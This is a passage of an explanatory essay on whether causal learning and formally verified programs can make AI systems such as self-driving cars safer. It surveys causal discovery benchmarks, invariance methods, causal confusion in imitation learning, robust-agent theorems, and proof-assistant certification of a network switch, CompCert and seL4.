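The direction methods do only a little better on real pairs of variables than guessing, which would get 50% right. The Tübingen benchmark collects pairs whose causal direction is already known. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that two specialised methods, SLOPPY and HECI, each got 60.3% of these pairs right. With the benchmark's own weights, which count some pairs more than others, SLOPPY scored 69.8% and HECI 68.9%.

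An experiment is more dependable. If a computer switched the braking aid on or off at random, fog would no longer influence its use, and the raw collision rates would settle at 5.5% with the aid on and 11% with it off. About 400 trips in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. Real crashes are much rarer. Waymo's comparison put the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate a trial of a device that halves injury crashes would need about 12 million miles in each group. A developer can experiment far more cheaply in a simulator, but the results depend on how well its programmers modelled cause and effect.

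### The assumptions

The PC algorithm assumes that there are **no hidden confounders**, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. If the data left out rain, wiper use and braking distance would stay correlated whichever variables the algorithm held fixed, so it would leave a link between them. Other algorithms allow for hidden common causes but leave more of the graph undecided.

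It also assumes **faithfulness**, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Jakob Runge of the University of Potsdam describes the idea in an interview with Zimmermann in *Recognizing Patterns, Finding Causes*, saying that correlations arise from causal relationships and that causal relationships in turn lead to correlations.

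Engineers build some machines to achieve exact cancellation. On a hill, cruise control opens the throttle just enough to offset the slope. If it works perfectly, the car's speed is independent of both slope and throttle, even though both strongly affect it. A discovery algorithm would then produce a model in which neither affects speed. A better controller may therefore make the car's recorded data more misleading. Kugler and colleagues accept that faithfulness holds for nearly all settings of many standard models, but note that systems governed by fixed mechanisms can naturally violate it.

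Kugler and colleagues also question why researchers treat faithfulness as the basic assumption. A rival condition uses only correlations and requires them to be zero exactly where the graph implies it. Neither condition implies the other and nobody can test either, yet the field has built mostly on faithfulness, which they attribute to convention. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to use a learned graph as safety evidence, because an auditor would have to accept an assumption that specialists have chosen largely out of habit.

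The last requirement is **enough data**. With a finite sample, a test can miss a weak dependence or find one that isn't there. PC uses each result to decide what to test next, so an early mistake can lead to others. Effects that nearly cancel are especially hard to detect. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) tested neural causal discovery methods on large simulated datasets that met all the theoretical assumptions. The methods still did poorly, and they did worse the closer the data came to violating faithfulness.

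### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. For the braking aid, they are:

- **Seeing:** how often do cars with the aid on collide?
- **Doing:** how often would cars collide if everyone switched the aid on?
- **Imagining:** this car collided with the aid on. Would it have collided with the aid off?

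Answers at a higher level of the causal hierarchy determine the answers at lower levels. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that the reverse almost never holds. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that, for almost all structural causal models, observations do not determine the effects of interventions. Here "almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random would have zero probability of being one.

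More data of the same kind does not help either. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of models in which even unlimited observations leave out an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of variables.

The theorem rules out learning causal knowledge from passive recordings alone, however many cars supply them. Causal learning is still possible with other information. The fog calculation, for example, gave an answer at the second level because it used a graph as well as the data.

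Similarly, knowing the overall effect of an intervention is not always enough to work out what would have happened without it in a particular case, and this affects the question of responsibility that Mainzer raises. Suppose that a perfect randomised trial of the braking aid gives collision rates of 5.5% with the aid and 11% without it. In one model that fits these figures, the aid never causes a collision, so every car that crashed with it on would have crashed anyway. In another, the aid prevents every collision that would have happened without it, but causes half as many new ones. No such trial can distinguish the two models, yet the manufacturer is blameless for every crash with the aid on in the first and responsible for every one in the second. To decide between them, an investigator has to know how the aid works, for instance from its code and sensor logs.

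### When the variables are in the pictures

These methods assume a table with columns for variables such as fog, speed and collisions, but a car's camera produces only millions of pixel values, and no single pixel causes an outcome such as a collision. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables and the causal graph that connects them together, directly from images.

Causal variables are hard to learn from images because many sets of variables can explain the same images. If two hidden variables are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, any rotated mixture of them has the same distribution, and a suitably altered camera model turns that mixture into exactly the same images. A learner therefore cannot tell from the images alone which pair is real. Researchers supply extra information, such as images taken before and after interventions, several sensors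 viewing the same scene, or video with a record of when each variable was changed from outside.

The method can succeed under controlled conditions. For example, *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph of four on/off variables from 10,000 computer-generated images of balls and a seesaw.

Learning causes from real camera images is harder. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a tunnel in which a coloured lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The researchers controlled the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the two filter angles, so they knew all five causes of each image. They tested three leading methods, one for each kind of extra information.

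None of the three methods recovered the five causes consistently. The first method received 60,000 images, including a set for an intervention on each cause. Its recovered variables scored 0.285 for how well they matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect, and five runs from different starting points gave very different graphs. It scored 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel. Gamella and colleagues attribute the worse result on real images to noise in the lamp and camera, which the method's theory leaves out. The second method found the colours but not the filter angles, and the third failed on both real and simulated images.

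The images did contain the information, since an ordinary network trained on the correct answers could read off both the colours and the angles. Runge, who took part in this study, says in Zimmermann's interview that methods for inferring causes cannot yet really handle large amounts of unstructured data, and that one could speak of "causal AI" only once they can.

Developers of self-driving cars can avoid much of the problem by having people label fog and pedestrians in thousands of images and training detectors on the labels. The causal model then has named variables, but it also has the detectors' errors. Suppose a fog detector is right 80% of the time in both kinds of weather, and its mistakes are unrelated to the braking aid. Adjusting for the detector's output instead of the true weather gives collision rates of 8.5% with the aid on and 5.0% with it off, so the aid still looks harmful.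 With a detector that is right 95% of the time, the rates are 6.9% and 8.2%. The aid now correctly looks helpful, but it seems to cut risk by 15% instead of by half. A detector may therefore be accurate enough for driving but not for working out causes.

### Results on real data

Most tests of discovery methods use simulated data because the tester then knows the true graph. Results on simulated data have been a poor guide to results on real data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets, ranging from abalone measurements to protein signals. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

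The leading methods are neural networks that have already trained on large numbers of simulated causal systems. The table gives F1 scores from observations alone:

| Method | Random simulated systems | Simulated everyday processes | Simulated scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

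The method that scored best on simulated data lost about two thirds of its score on real data, where the highest score was 0.39. If a method with that score adds false arrows as often as it misses true ones, about three in five of its arrows are wrong and it misses about three in five of the true ones. TabCausal scored highest on the seven real datasets that include experiments, with 0.46. Some methods improved when they received the experimental data, while others did not change or got worse.

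Beyond a certain point, more observations help little. In simulations with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows of data to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because more rows cannot distinguish between causal graphs that fit the data equally well.

The scores on real data may be somewhat too harsh. Li and colleagues point out that the reference graphs come from experts or earlier experiments, and nobody has verified them independently. Some arrows that count as errors could be right, but a user without a reliable reference graph can't tell which ones.

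One of these datasets, on signals between 11 proteins, has been a standard test since 2005. *Causal Discovery via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports a method that recovered four of five well-known networks without error from samples of 1,000 cases. On the protein data, the best graph it found was nine changes away from a reference graph with only 17 arrows.

Rivers offer a more trustworthy reference because water flows downhill, so upstream stations affect those downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) collected five years of readings from over a thousand German measuring stations and compared discovery methods with a crude rule that points the arrow from the station with less water to the one with more. On random groups of five stations, the rule scored 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of the established methods scored 0.80, and a popular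 method derived from PC scored 0.65. When the stations lay along a single chain, a version of the rule that links each station to the next larger one matched or slightly outperformed the best discovery method.

These scores are probably too high, since Stein and colleagues chose each method's settings knowing the correct answers. As expected, hidden confounders lowered the scores. When the researchers removed a station where a river splits, the best method's score on groups of five fell to 0.72. The crude rule did well because it used a known fact about rivers, which supports Mainzer's later view that causal learning depends on laws from the field being studied.

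### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

A language model may be able to supply such facts. It can often identify which of two variables causes the other from their names alone. This works very well on the standard test networks, partly because the answers were in the models' training data. The most popular of these networks is Asia, a small textbook example from 1988 about smoking and lung disease. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the model gpt-5-nano listed the links in Asia almost perfectly from memory, but it could reproduce little or nothing of the other networks.

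Srivastava and colleagues therefore built tests from graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. A language-model method that scored 0.93 on Asia scored 0.54 on a new 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease. Feeding the model's guesses into the PC algorithm raised the score to 0.67, higher than either achieved alone. A perfect score may not be a reasonable target, because the five experts disagreed a good deal about the Alzheimer's graph, which includes every arrow that at least two of them accepted.

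Other studies find that performance varies widely by subject. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a Qwen3 model given the same style of prompt scored 0.84 on a variant of Asia and 0.40 on a network of rivers. On Alarm, a medical network with 37 variables, *CauScientist* (2026) counted about 62 wrong links from a language model alone, 19 from a statistical method and 18 from the two together. Memorisation doesn't explain every good result. When *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, replaced descriptive variable names with neutral ones, performance dropped clearly only on data about one kind of messaging software.

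Most of these tests used small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well have more causal knowledge. That knowledge would help a safety engineer most with causes that people have already written about, such as the effect of rain on braking. It would help less with a fault in one company's new software, because no textbook describes the cause.

At present, causal discovery is best used to decide which experiments to run. Runge gives the example of genetics, where experiments are expensive and a causal model can identify the gene combinations most worth testing. Engineers investigating the school buses can experiment more easily than geneticists, because they own the software and can replay the same recorded approach to a bus with one component changed. They could use a learned graph to choose which component to change first.

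## Whether causal models hold up better when conditions change

The main safety argument for causal learning is that a causal model should keep working when conditions change, such as when a car moves to a new city or a hospital buys a new scanner. A statistical learner uses any pattern that predicts the outcome, and many patterns depend on local circumstances. Causal relations should depend less on those circumstances. The theory is sound, but in the largest tests on real data, models restricted to causes handled distribution shift no better than ordinary models, and often worse.

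### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose a new city differs from the old one only by interventions on variables other than braking distance. The assignment for braking distance is then the same in both cities, and so is its distribution given all its direct causes. The association between wipers and braking distance may differ, because it depends on the local weather and on drivers' habits.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method for finding causes. It needs data from at least two environments. In an invented example, cars take 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 45 on a wet one. In city A it rains on 180 of every 1,000 trips, and drivers use their wipers on all of those and on 20 dry trips. City B is dusty. It rains on only 30 trips in 1,000, but drivers also use their wipers on 70 dry trips to clean the windscreen.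 The average stopping distances are:

| Trips | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7 m | 30.5 m |
| Wipers on | 43.5 m | 34.5 m |
| Raining | 45 m | 45 m |
| Raining with wipers on | 45 m | 45 m |

The method tries every set of predictors, including the empty set.

1. It fits one model to the data from all environments, using only the predictors in the set.
2. It tests whether the model's errors have the same distribution in every environment. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) notes that the usual test compares their means and variances.
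3. It rejects the set if the errors differ.
4. It reports only the predictors that appear in every set that passed.

In this example, the empty set and wipers alone both fail. Rain alone passes, and so does rain with wipers, because wipers add no information once rain is known. Rain is the only variable in both passing sets, so the method returns rain. If the tests run at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable the method returns is a direct cause.

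Unlike the PC algorithm, this method does not assume faithfulness, and the analyst need not know how the environments differ. But it does assume that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself. If cars in city B had better brakes, even rain would fail the test. The basic method also assumes that no hidden confounder influences the outcome.

The method is cautious and often selects no predictors. With data from city A alone, every set would pass, including the empty set, so no predictor would appear in all of them. The same would happen if it rained equally often in both cities. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) attributes the method's shortcomings to environments that differ in too few variables, or in uninformative ones.

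### When it pays to ignore a correlation

Even someone who knows the causes may do better by also using other predictors, because the theoretical guarantee covers only the worst case. If a new environment can change the predictors by any amount, a model that uses all the direct causes and nothing else has the smallest possible worst-case error. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) describes the required shifts as "sufficiently strong".

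How strong they must be is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a hospital predicts the severity Y of a disease from a patient's exposure to a toxin X, which is a cause, and a blood test Z, which is an effect:

- Y := X + N
- Z := Y + M

N and M are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from exposure alone is X, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both exposure and Z is (X + Z)/2, with a mean squared error of ½.

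Now suppose the laboratory buys an analyser that reads s units too high. The prediction from exposure does not change, so its mean squared error is still 1. The error of the prediction that uses the test becomes (N − M − s)/2, and its mean square is ½ + s²/4. This is greater than 1 only if s is greater than √2, so the hospital gains by ignoring the test only if the analyser is off by more than about 1.4 times the test's normal noise. If it is off by four times the noise, the model that uses the test has a mean squared error of 4.5.

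A safety engineer might reasonably accept lower accuracy in ordinary conditions to limit the worst-case error. But a causal model limits that error only if it includes all the direct causes of the outcome and the outcome still depends on them in the same way when conditions change.

### Copying the brake light

In imitation learning, a network is trained on recordings to predict an expert's actions, then acts by itself. A correlation that held in the recordings can then fail. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the network's input includes the dashboard, it can predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking. When the dashboard is hidden, the network has to rely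 on the pedestrian to predict braking, and it drives better.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect from the brake-light thought experiment on two standard control problems and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair an extra input, the expert's previous action. In the games, this was a symbol printed on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act, the network with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the held-back actions better than the other network but played worse.

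De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and covered a distance of 145 against 269. The collision counts varied widely, with spreads of 5.72 and 2.55. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, though Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to it.

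In both experiments, the usual test on held-back recordings gave the worse performer the better score. The distribution shifts as soon as a network starts driving, even in the same city, because its own actions lead to situations that the expert's recordings do not contain.

De Haan and colleagues fixed the problem by experiment. They trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets and favoured those that scored well. On the control problems, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed symbol. It worked less well when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed causes with other variables, a difficulty that camera images also pose.

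They tried this only in simple settings where they had planted the misleading input themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs no trial runs and handles more realistic tasks. But the method targets one known fault, the habit of repeating the previous action, so people must know in advance which correlation will mislead the network.

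### Causal methods against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the broadest early comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out. They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. One of the eight, invariant risk minimization (IRM), adapts the idea behind invariant causal prediction to neural networks. It trains the network to represent images so that the same simple classifier is best in every training domain.

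Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and found almost no difference between ordinary training and specialised methods. On the unseen domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%. Earlier studies had reported larger gains, probably in part because they compared new methods with weak versions of ordinary training. DomainBed's version of ordinary training used a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered copies of the training images.

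IRM did beat ordinary training on one dataset, Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in the training domains but misleads in the test domain. IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%, but only when the researchers chose each method's settings with data from the test domain. A car maker cannot tune its software this way for conditions it has not yet met. When the researchers used data from the training domains instead, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

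*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a clearer success on the same dataset. With the colour cue reversed, accuracy was 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 59.9% for the paper's own causal method. A causal method can therefore be much more accurate when researchers have built the data around one misleading cue, but real data rarely have such a simple structure.

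Causal features are hard to identify in images, so DomainBed tests causal methods but not causal features themselves. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested such features directly on 16 prediction tasks with named variables, from unemployment to hospital deaths. They used published research to classify each task's variables. In predicting diabetes, for example, education is a cause, obesity is arguably one, and high blood pressure is an effect. They then trained standard models on each group of variables and tested the models on new populations.

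Models that used every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new populations. They also tended to lose less accuracy when applied to new populations. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes lost significantly more. In the five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy on new populations.

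Specialised causal methods, including IRM, did no better than standard models trained on the arguable causes. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks it was tried on. The PC algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

The comparison put causal models at a disadvantage because Nastl and Hardt counted only the clearest causes. For hospital deaths, they accepted 5 of 7,491 variables. In seven of the 16 tasks, a model limited to these causes did little more than predict the most common answer. But adding all the arguable causes did not reverse the result, nor did adding or removing single variables.

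*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation of several supposed causes to the outcome varied between populations, while some of the other variables were stable. On this view, the experiment shows that the theory's assumptions failed, not that stable causes are poor predictors. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, saying their results do not contradict the theory. But an engineer would have to choose causes in much the same way, so her model could have the same problem.

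The effect of a cause can change with circumstances. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. A model that includes class size but omits whatever made the results differ between the two states has an incomplete set of causes, and Peters and colleagues warned that such a set may not be invariant. Correlations can also be very stable. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a biological marker and a disease may share a common cause through mechanisms that are the same in everyone. The marker would then probably predict the disease in another population too, even though it does not cause it.

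More recent results are more favorable to causal methods, though in each case they come from the method's developers. *CAFE* (2026) uses a rough causal graph to guide how it constructs new variables from old ones. Under artificial shifts, its accuracy fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based rivals. Those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, so the natural shifts are better evidence. On American census data, CAFE kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the test data came from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014. In two of those three shifts, one rival did worse than a model using the original variables.

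*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better accuracy when conditions change. Its method chooses variables that predict well on average and about equally well in every environment, whether or not they are causes. In intensive care, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a network that uses only direct causes, which is meant to help it work in new hospitals. A version then fine-tuned on all the variables did even better. Causal knowledge seems more useful for guiding a model than for limiting its inputs.

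### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind started from an agent that copes with changed conditions and asked what it must have learned.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. A shift is an intervention that fixes a variable's value or changes it by a set rule, such as adding 2. Shifts can also be random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

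Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all such tasks, an agent that decides optimally under every mixture has learned the true causal model, in the sense that its decisions determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, in which weak causal links may be missing and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions under all these shifts.

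An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. A car can drive slowly, for a payoff of 0, or fast, for a payoff of 1 on a clear road and −4 on ice. Driving fast is better as long as the chance of ice is below 20%. An experimenter wants to know q = P(ice | do(cold)), the probability that chilling the road produces ice. She tells the car that she chilled the road with probability p and otherwise cleared it of ice. The chance of ice is then pq, so an optimal car slows down once pq exceeds 0.2. If it switches at p = 0.5, she can infer that q is 0.4. The proof repeats this with other mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

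The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- **The decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff.** This holds for a diagnosis but not for most driving, since braking changes what other drivers do. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to tasks in which decisions do have such effects.
- **The best decision depends on the state of the world.** Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about it.
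- **The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable,** including those it cannot observe. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the model.

In 2025, Richens and Everitt followed this with *General agents contain world models*, whose title makes a broader claim. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that claim to agents that see only part of their surroundings in a world governed partly by chance.

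Under the 2024 theorem, a robust agent needs a causal model, however it was trained. A supporter of Mainzer might take this as a reason to add causal learning, but it could equally mean that capable statistical learners acquire causal models without it. The evidence favours the second interpretation, at least for part of a causal model. Ordinary training matched the causal methods on DomainBed and beat them on Nastl and Hardt's tables. Richens and Everitt also cite a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello but formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

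However, a learner cannot work out causal relationships that its data leave undetermined. Richens and Everitt stress that training rewards an agent for learning a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that passive recordings almost never determine the effects of interventions, so a network trained only on them may not cope with every change in conditions. Experiments resolved the causal confusion in De Haan and colleagues' networks. Developers therefore have more reason to collect data from experiments and varied conditions than to add a separate causal-learning algorithm.

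A developer also can't use the theorem as evidence that a car is safe. To conclude that the car has learned a causal model, she would first have to show that it copes with a very wide range of shifts, which is what she wanted to find out. Waymo's cars, for example, have coped with driving in several cities but not with the floods in Atlanta.

Neither interpretation gives an auditor a model to inspect. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. Their method requires data on the controller's decisions under a huge range of interventions, and they have demonstrated it only in simulated worlds as small as two hidden on/off variables. The theorem shows that the controller's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but it doesn't show that the network stores one in readable form. *An Introduction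 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that any policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model, so even the term is loose.

Interpretability researchers can so far recover only fragments of a large network's reasoning. Adding a method such as IRM does not help, because it produces another neural network rather than a causal graph. A developer could build a separate, readable causal model, but she would still have to show that the network's decisions agree with it.

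## How a program is certified with a proof assistant

The other half of Mainzer's proposal is to certify programs, which is meant to cover cases that nobody has tried. Engineers have used proof assistants to certify a compiler and the core of an operating system. The compiler is the best-documented case, and every known error in it was outside the proof, either in a specification or in an unverified part.

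### Proofs as programs

Programmers assign types to data, such as "number" or "list of names", and a type checker rejects a program that supplies a list where the code needs a number. In 1969 the logician W. A. Howard observed that the same check can verify a proof, because a proposition can be read as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. Logicians call this the Curry-Howard correspondence.

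| Proposition | A proof of it |
|---|---|
| A and B | A pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A implies B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| P(x) for every x | A function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| P(y) for some y | A pair containing a particular y and a proof of P(y) |

Mainzer's slides give the example A → (B → A), which means that if A holds, then B implies A. Its proof is the program λa.λb.a, which takes a proof of A, then a proof of B, and returns the proof of A. The type checker confirms that the result has type A, and that completes the proof.

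A false proposition corresponds to a type with no values, so it must be impossible to write a program that returns a value of that type. A function that calls itself forever could be given any return type, including this one, because it never returns anything. To prevent this, Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant in Mainzer's example, accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) show in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that a user who switches this check off can prove a falsehood in a few lines.

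### A certified maximum

Suppose a programmer needs a function that finds the largest number in a list, where all the numbers are 0 or more. The specification is a proposition:

*For every non-empty list l, there is a number m such that m is in l and no number in l is greater than m.*

The proof is by induction on the length of the list.

1. If the list has one number, choose that number as m. It is in the list, and nothing in the list exceeds it.
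2. Otherwise the list is a number x followed by a shorter list. Assume that the shorter list has a maximum, m′.
3. If x ≤ m′, choose m′. It is in the list, x does not exceed it, and by assumption nothing else does.
4. If x > m′, choose x. It is in the list, and everything else is at most m′, which is smaller than x.

By the table above, a proof of "for every l there is an m" is a function that takes a list and returns a number together with a proof that the number is right. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec (2002), in *Certifying Circuits in Type Theory*, call such a function, with its accompanying proof, a certified program. Rocq can then erase the proof and keep the function, a step called extraction. What remains is ordinary code:

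- max of a list with one number x = x
- max of x followed by a shorter list = m′ if x ≤ m′, otherwise x, where m′ is the max of the shorter list

The assumption in step 2 has become a recursive call, and the two cases have become an "if".

Each condition in the specification is needed. The proof fails without "non-empty", because an empty list has no number to choose, so the programmer discovers this case before running anything. If "m is in l" were left out, a program that adds up the whole list would also satisfy the specification, since the sum is at least as large as every number in the list.

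People usually build such proofs with commands called tactics, such as "use induction", rather than writing them out in full. A tactic may have bugs or call an outside program, but this does no harm, because a comparatively small part of Rocq, the kernel, type-checks the finished proof from scratch. The kernel has also had bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, including one that let users prove a falsehood using a data type with more than 255 alternatives. They think it highly unlikely that an honest developer would trigger such a bug without noticing.

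### The network switch

Mainzer's worked example is the Fairisle switch, a circuit that engineers at Cambridge University built for a local network. It passes data from four input ports to four output ports. When data from two inputs is bound for the same output, the switch's arbitration unit selects which goes first. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec proved in Coq that this unit works as intended.

They described the unit twice, once as the circuit's gates and registers and once as the behaviour its designers wanted. Both descriptions are Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a set of states. At each clock tick, it reads an input i in its current state s, emits the output Out(i, s) and moves to the state Trans(i, s). An endless stream of inputs therefore produces an endless stream of outputs. The circuit is correct if, for every input stream, both machines produce the same output stream.

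No test could compare endless streams. The proof instead uses a relation R that pairs states of the circuit with states of the desired behaviour, and establishes three facts about it:

- R holds between the two starting states.
- Whenever R holds, both machines emit the same output for every input.
- Whenever R holds, it still holds after the next tick, whatever the input.

The outputs therefore agree at every tick. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec proved this once as a general theorem, which also allows conditions on the inputs, and reused it for each part of the circuit.

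The smallest part, a timing module, shows how it works. A signal f marks the start of a frame of data, and a is 1 if any input port is active. After a frame starts, the module should wait until a port is active, emit a 1 for a single tick to trigger arbitration, and go quiet again. The circuit does this with two one-bit registers, which update at each tick as follows:

- s₁ := a and s₂ and not f and not s₁
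- s₂ := f or (s₂ and not s₁)

The output is s₁. The relation R pairs each desired state with one setting of the registers:

| Desired state | (s₁, s₂) | Output | Next if f = 1 | Next if f = 0, a = 1 | Next if f = 0, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | Wait | Start | Start |
| Wait | (0, 1) | 0 | Wait | Route | Wait |
| Route | (1, 1) | 1 | Wait | Start | Start |

For the Wait row with f = 0 and a = 1, the formulas give s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1, which is the setting paired with Route, as required. There are three states and four combinations of f and a, so twelve such checks cover every input stream of any length, whereas a million ticks on a test bench would cover only one stream.

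The guarantee depends on the starting state. If the hardware powered up with its registers at (1, 0), which R pairs with nothing, the module would emit one stray trigger before returning to normal.

Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec verified the whole arbitration unit from its parts upwards. They proved that the timing module, the priority decoder and the block of four arbiters each match their intended behaviour. They had also proved that swapping a part for an equivalent one never changes what the assembled machine does. They could therefore replace all three circuits with their much simpler behaviours and show that these, wired together, match the intended behaviour of the whole unit. The description of that intended behaviour needs only five kinds of state, because each state also carries data, such as which input each output port served last.

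The full development, including its general theorems and a smaller case study, is about 13,000 lines long. The switch proof is still available in the Rocq package *coq-fairisle*.

The designers had described the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and no proof connects that description to the five-state machine. Mistakes in such translations are common enough to matter. Paul Curzon, who had earlier verified the same circuit with another proof assistant, reported losing a lot of time to errors in his specifications. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec caught some errors of this kind early by including the number of wires in each port's type, so that a port with the wrong number of wires fails the type check. Mainzer hopes to verify neural networks this way, but somebody would first have to write a Mealy machine that describes the network's desired behaviour.

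### A compiler and an operating-system kernel

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof in Coq that the instructions it produces do what the program does, provided the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

Random testing allowed a direct comparison of CompCert with ordinary compilers. Over three years, testers ran randomly generated C programs through eleven compilers and reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. They also found errors in CompCert. One version translated a comparison of −1 with a 0-or-1 value so that it gave false instead of true. This error and five like it were in the part that reads C code, which had no proof at the time. The testers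 found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler, but found none in CompCert's. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time testing its latest version without finding a wrong translation.

Ordinary compilers later narrowed the gap, at least on this test. GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, each compiled a million random programs without a detectable error, as CompCert did. By the rule of three, these runs only put each compiler's failure rate on such programs below about 3 in a million, so they can't show how much safer CompCert now is.

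Framatome, which makes safety systems for nuclear power stations, uses CompCert to compile software that can shut down a reactor. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the steps. Engineers draw a diagram from over 100 standard blocks, and a code generator turns it into C. The generator has no correctness proof, so a separately written program compares each piece of generated code with the diagram, block by block and wire by wire, before CompCert compiles it. Checking every output is often easier than proving the generator correct for all diagrams.

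Framatome pays for the assurance in speed. Each new optimisation in CompCert needs a proof, so it has fewer of them than its competitors.

The best-known verified program of any kind is seL4, an operating-system kernel, meaning the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Trustworthy Systems, the research group in Sydney that developed it, gives the following figures for the original project:

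| | seL4 |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, in the proof assistant Isabelle |
| Work | About 25 person-years |

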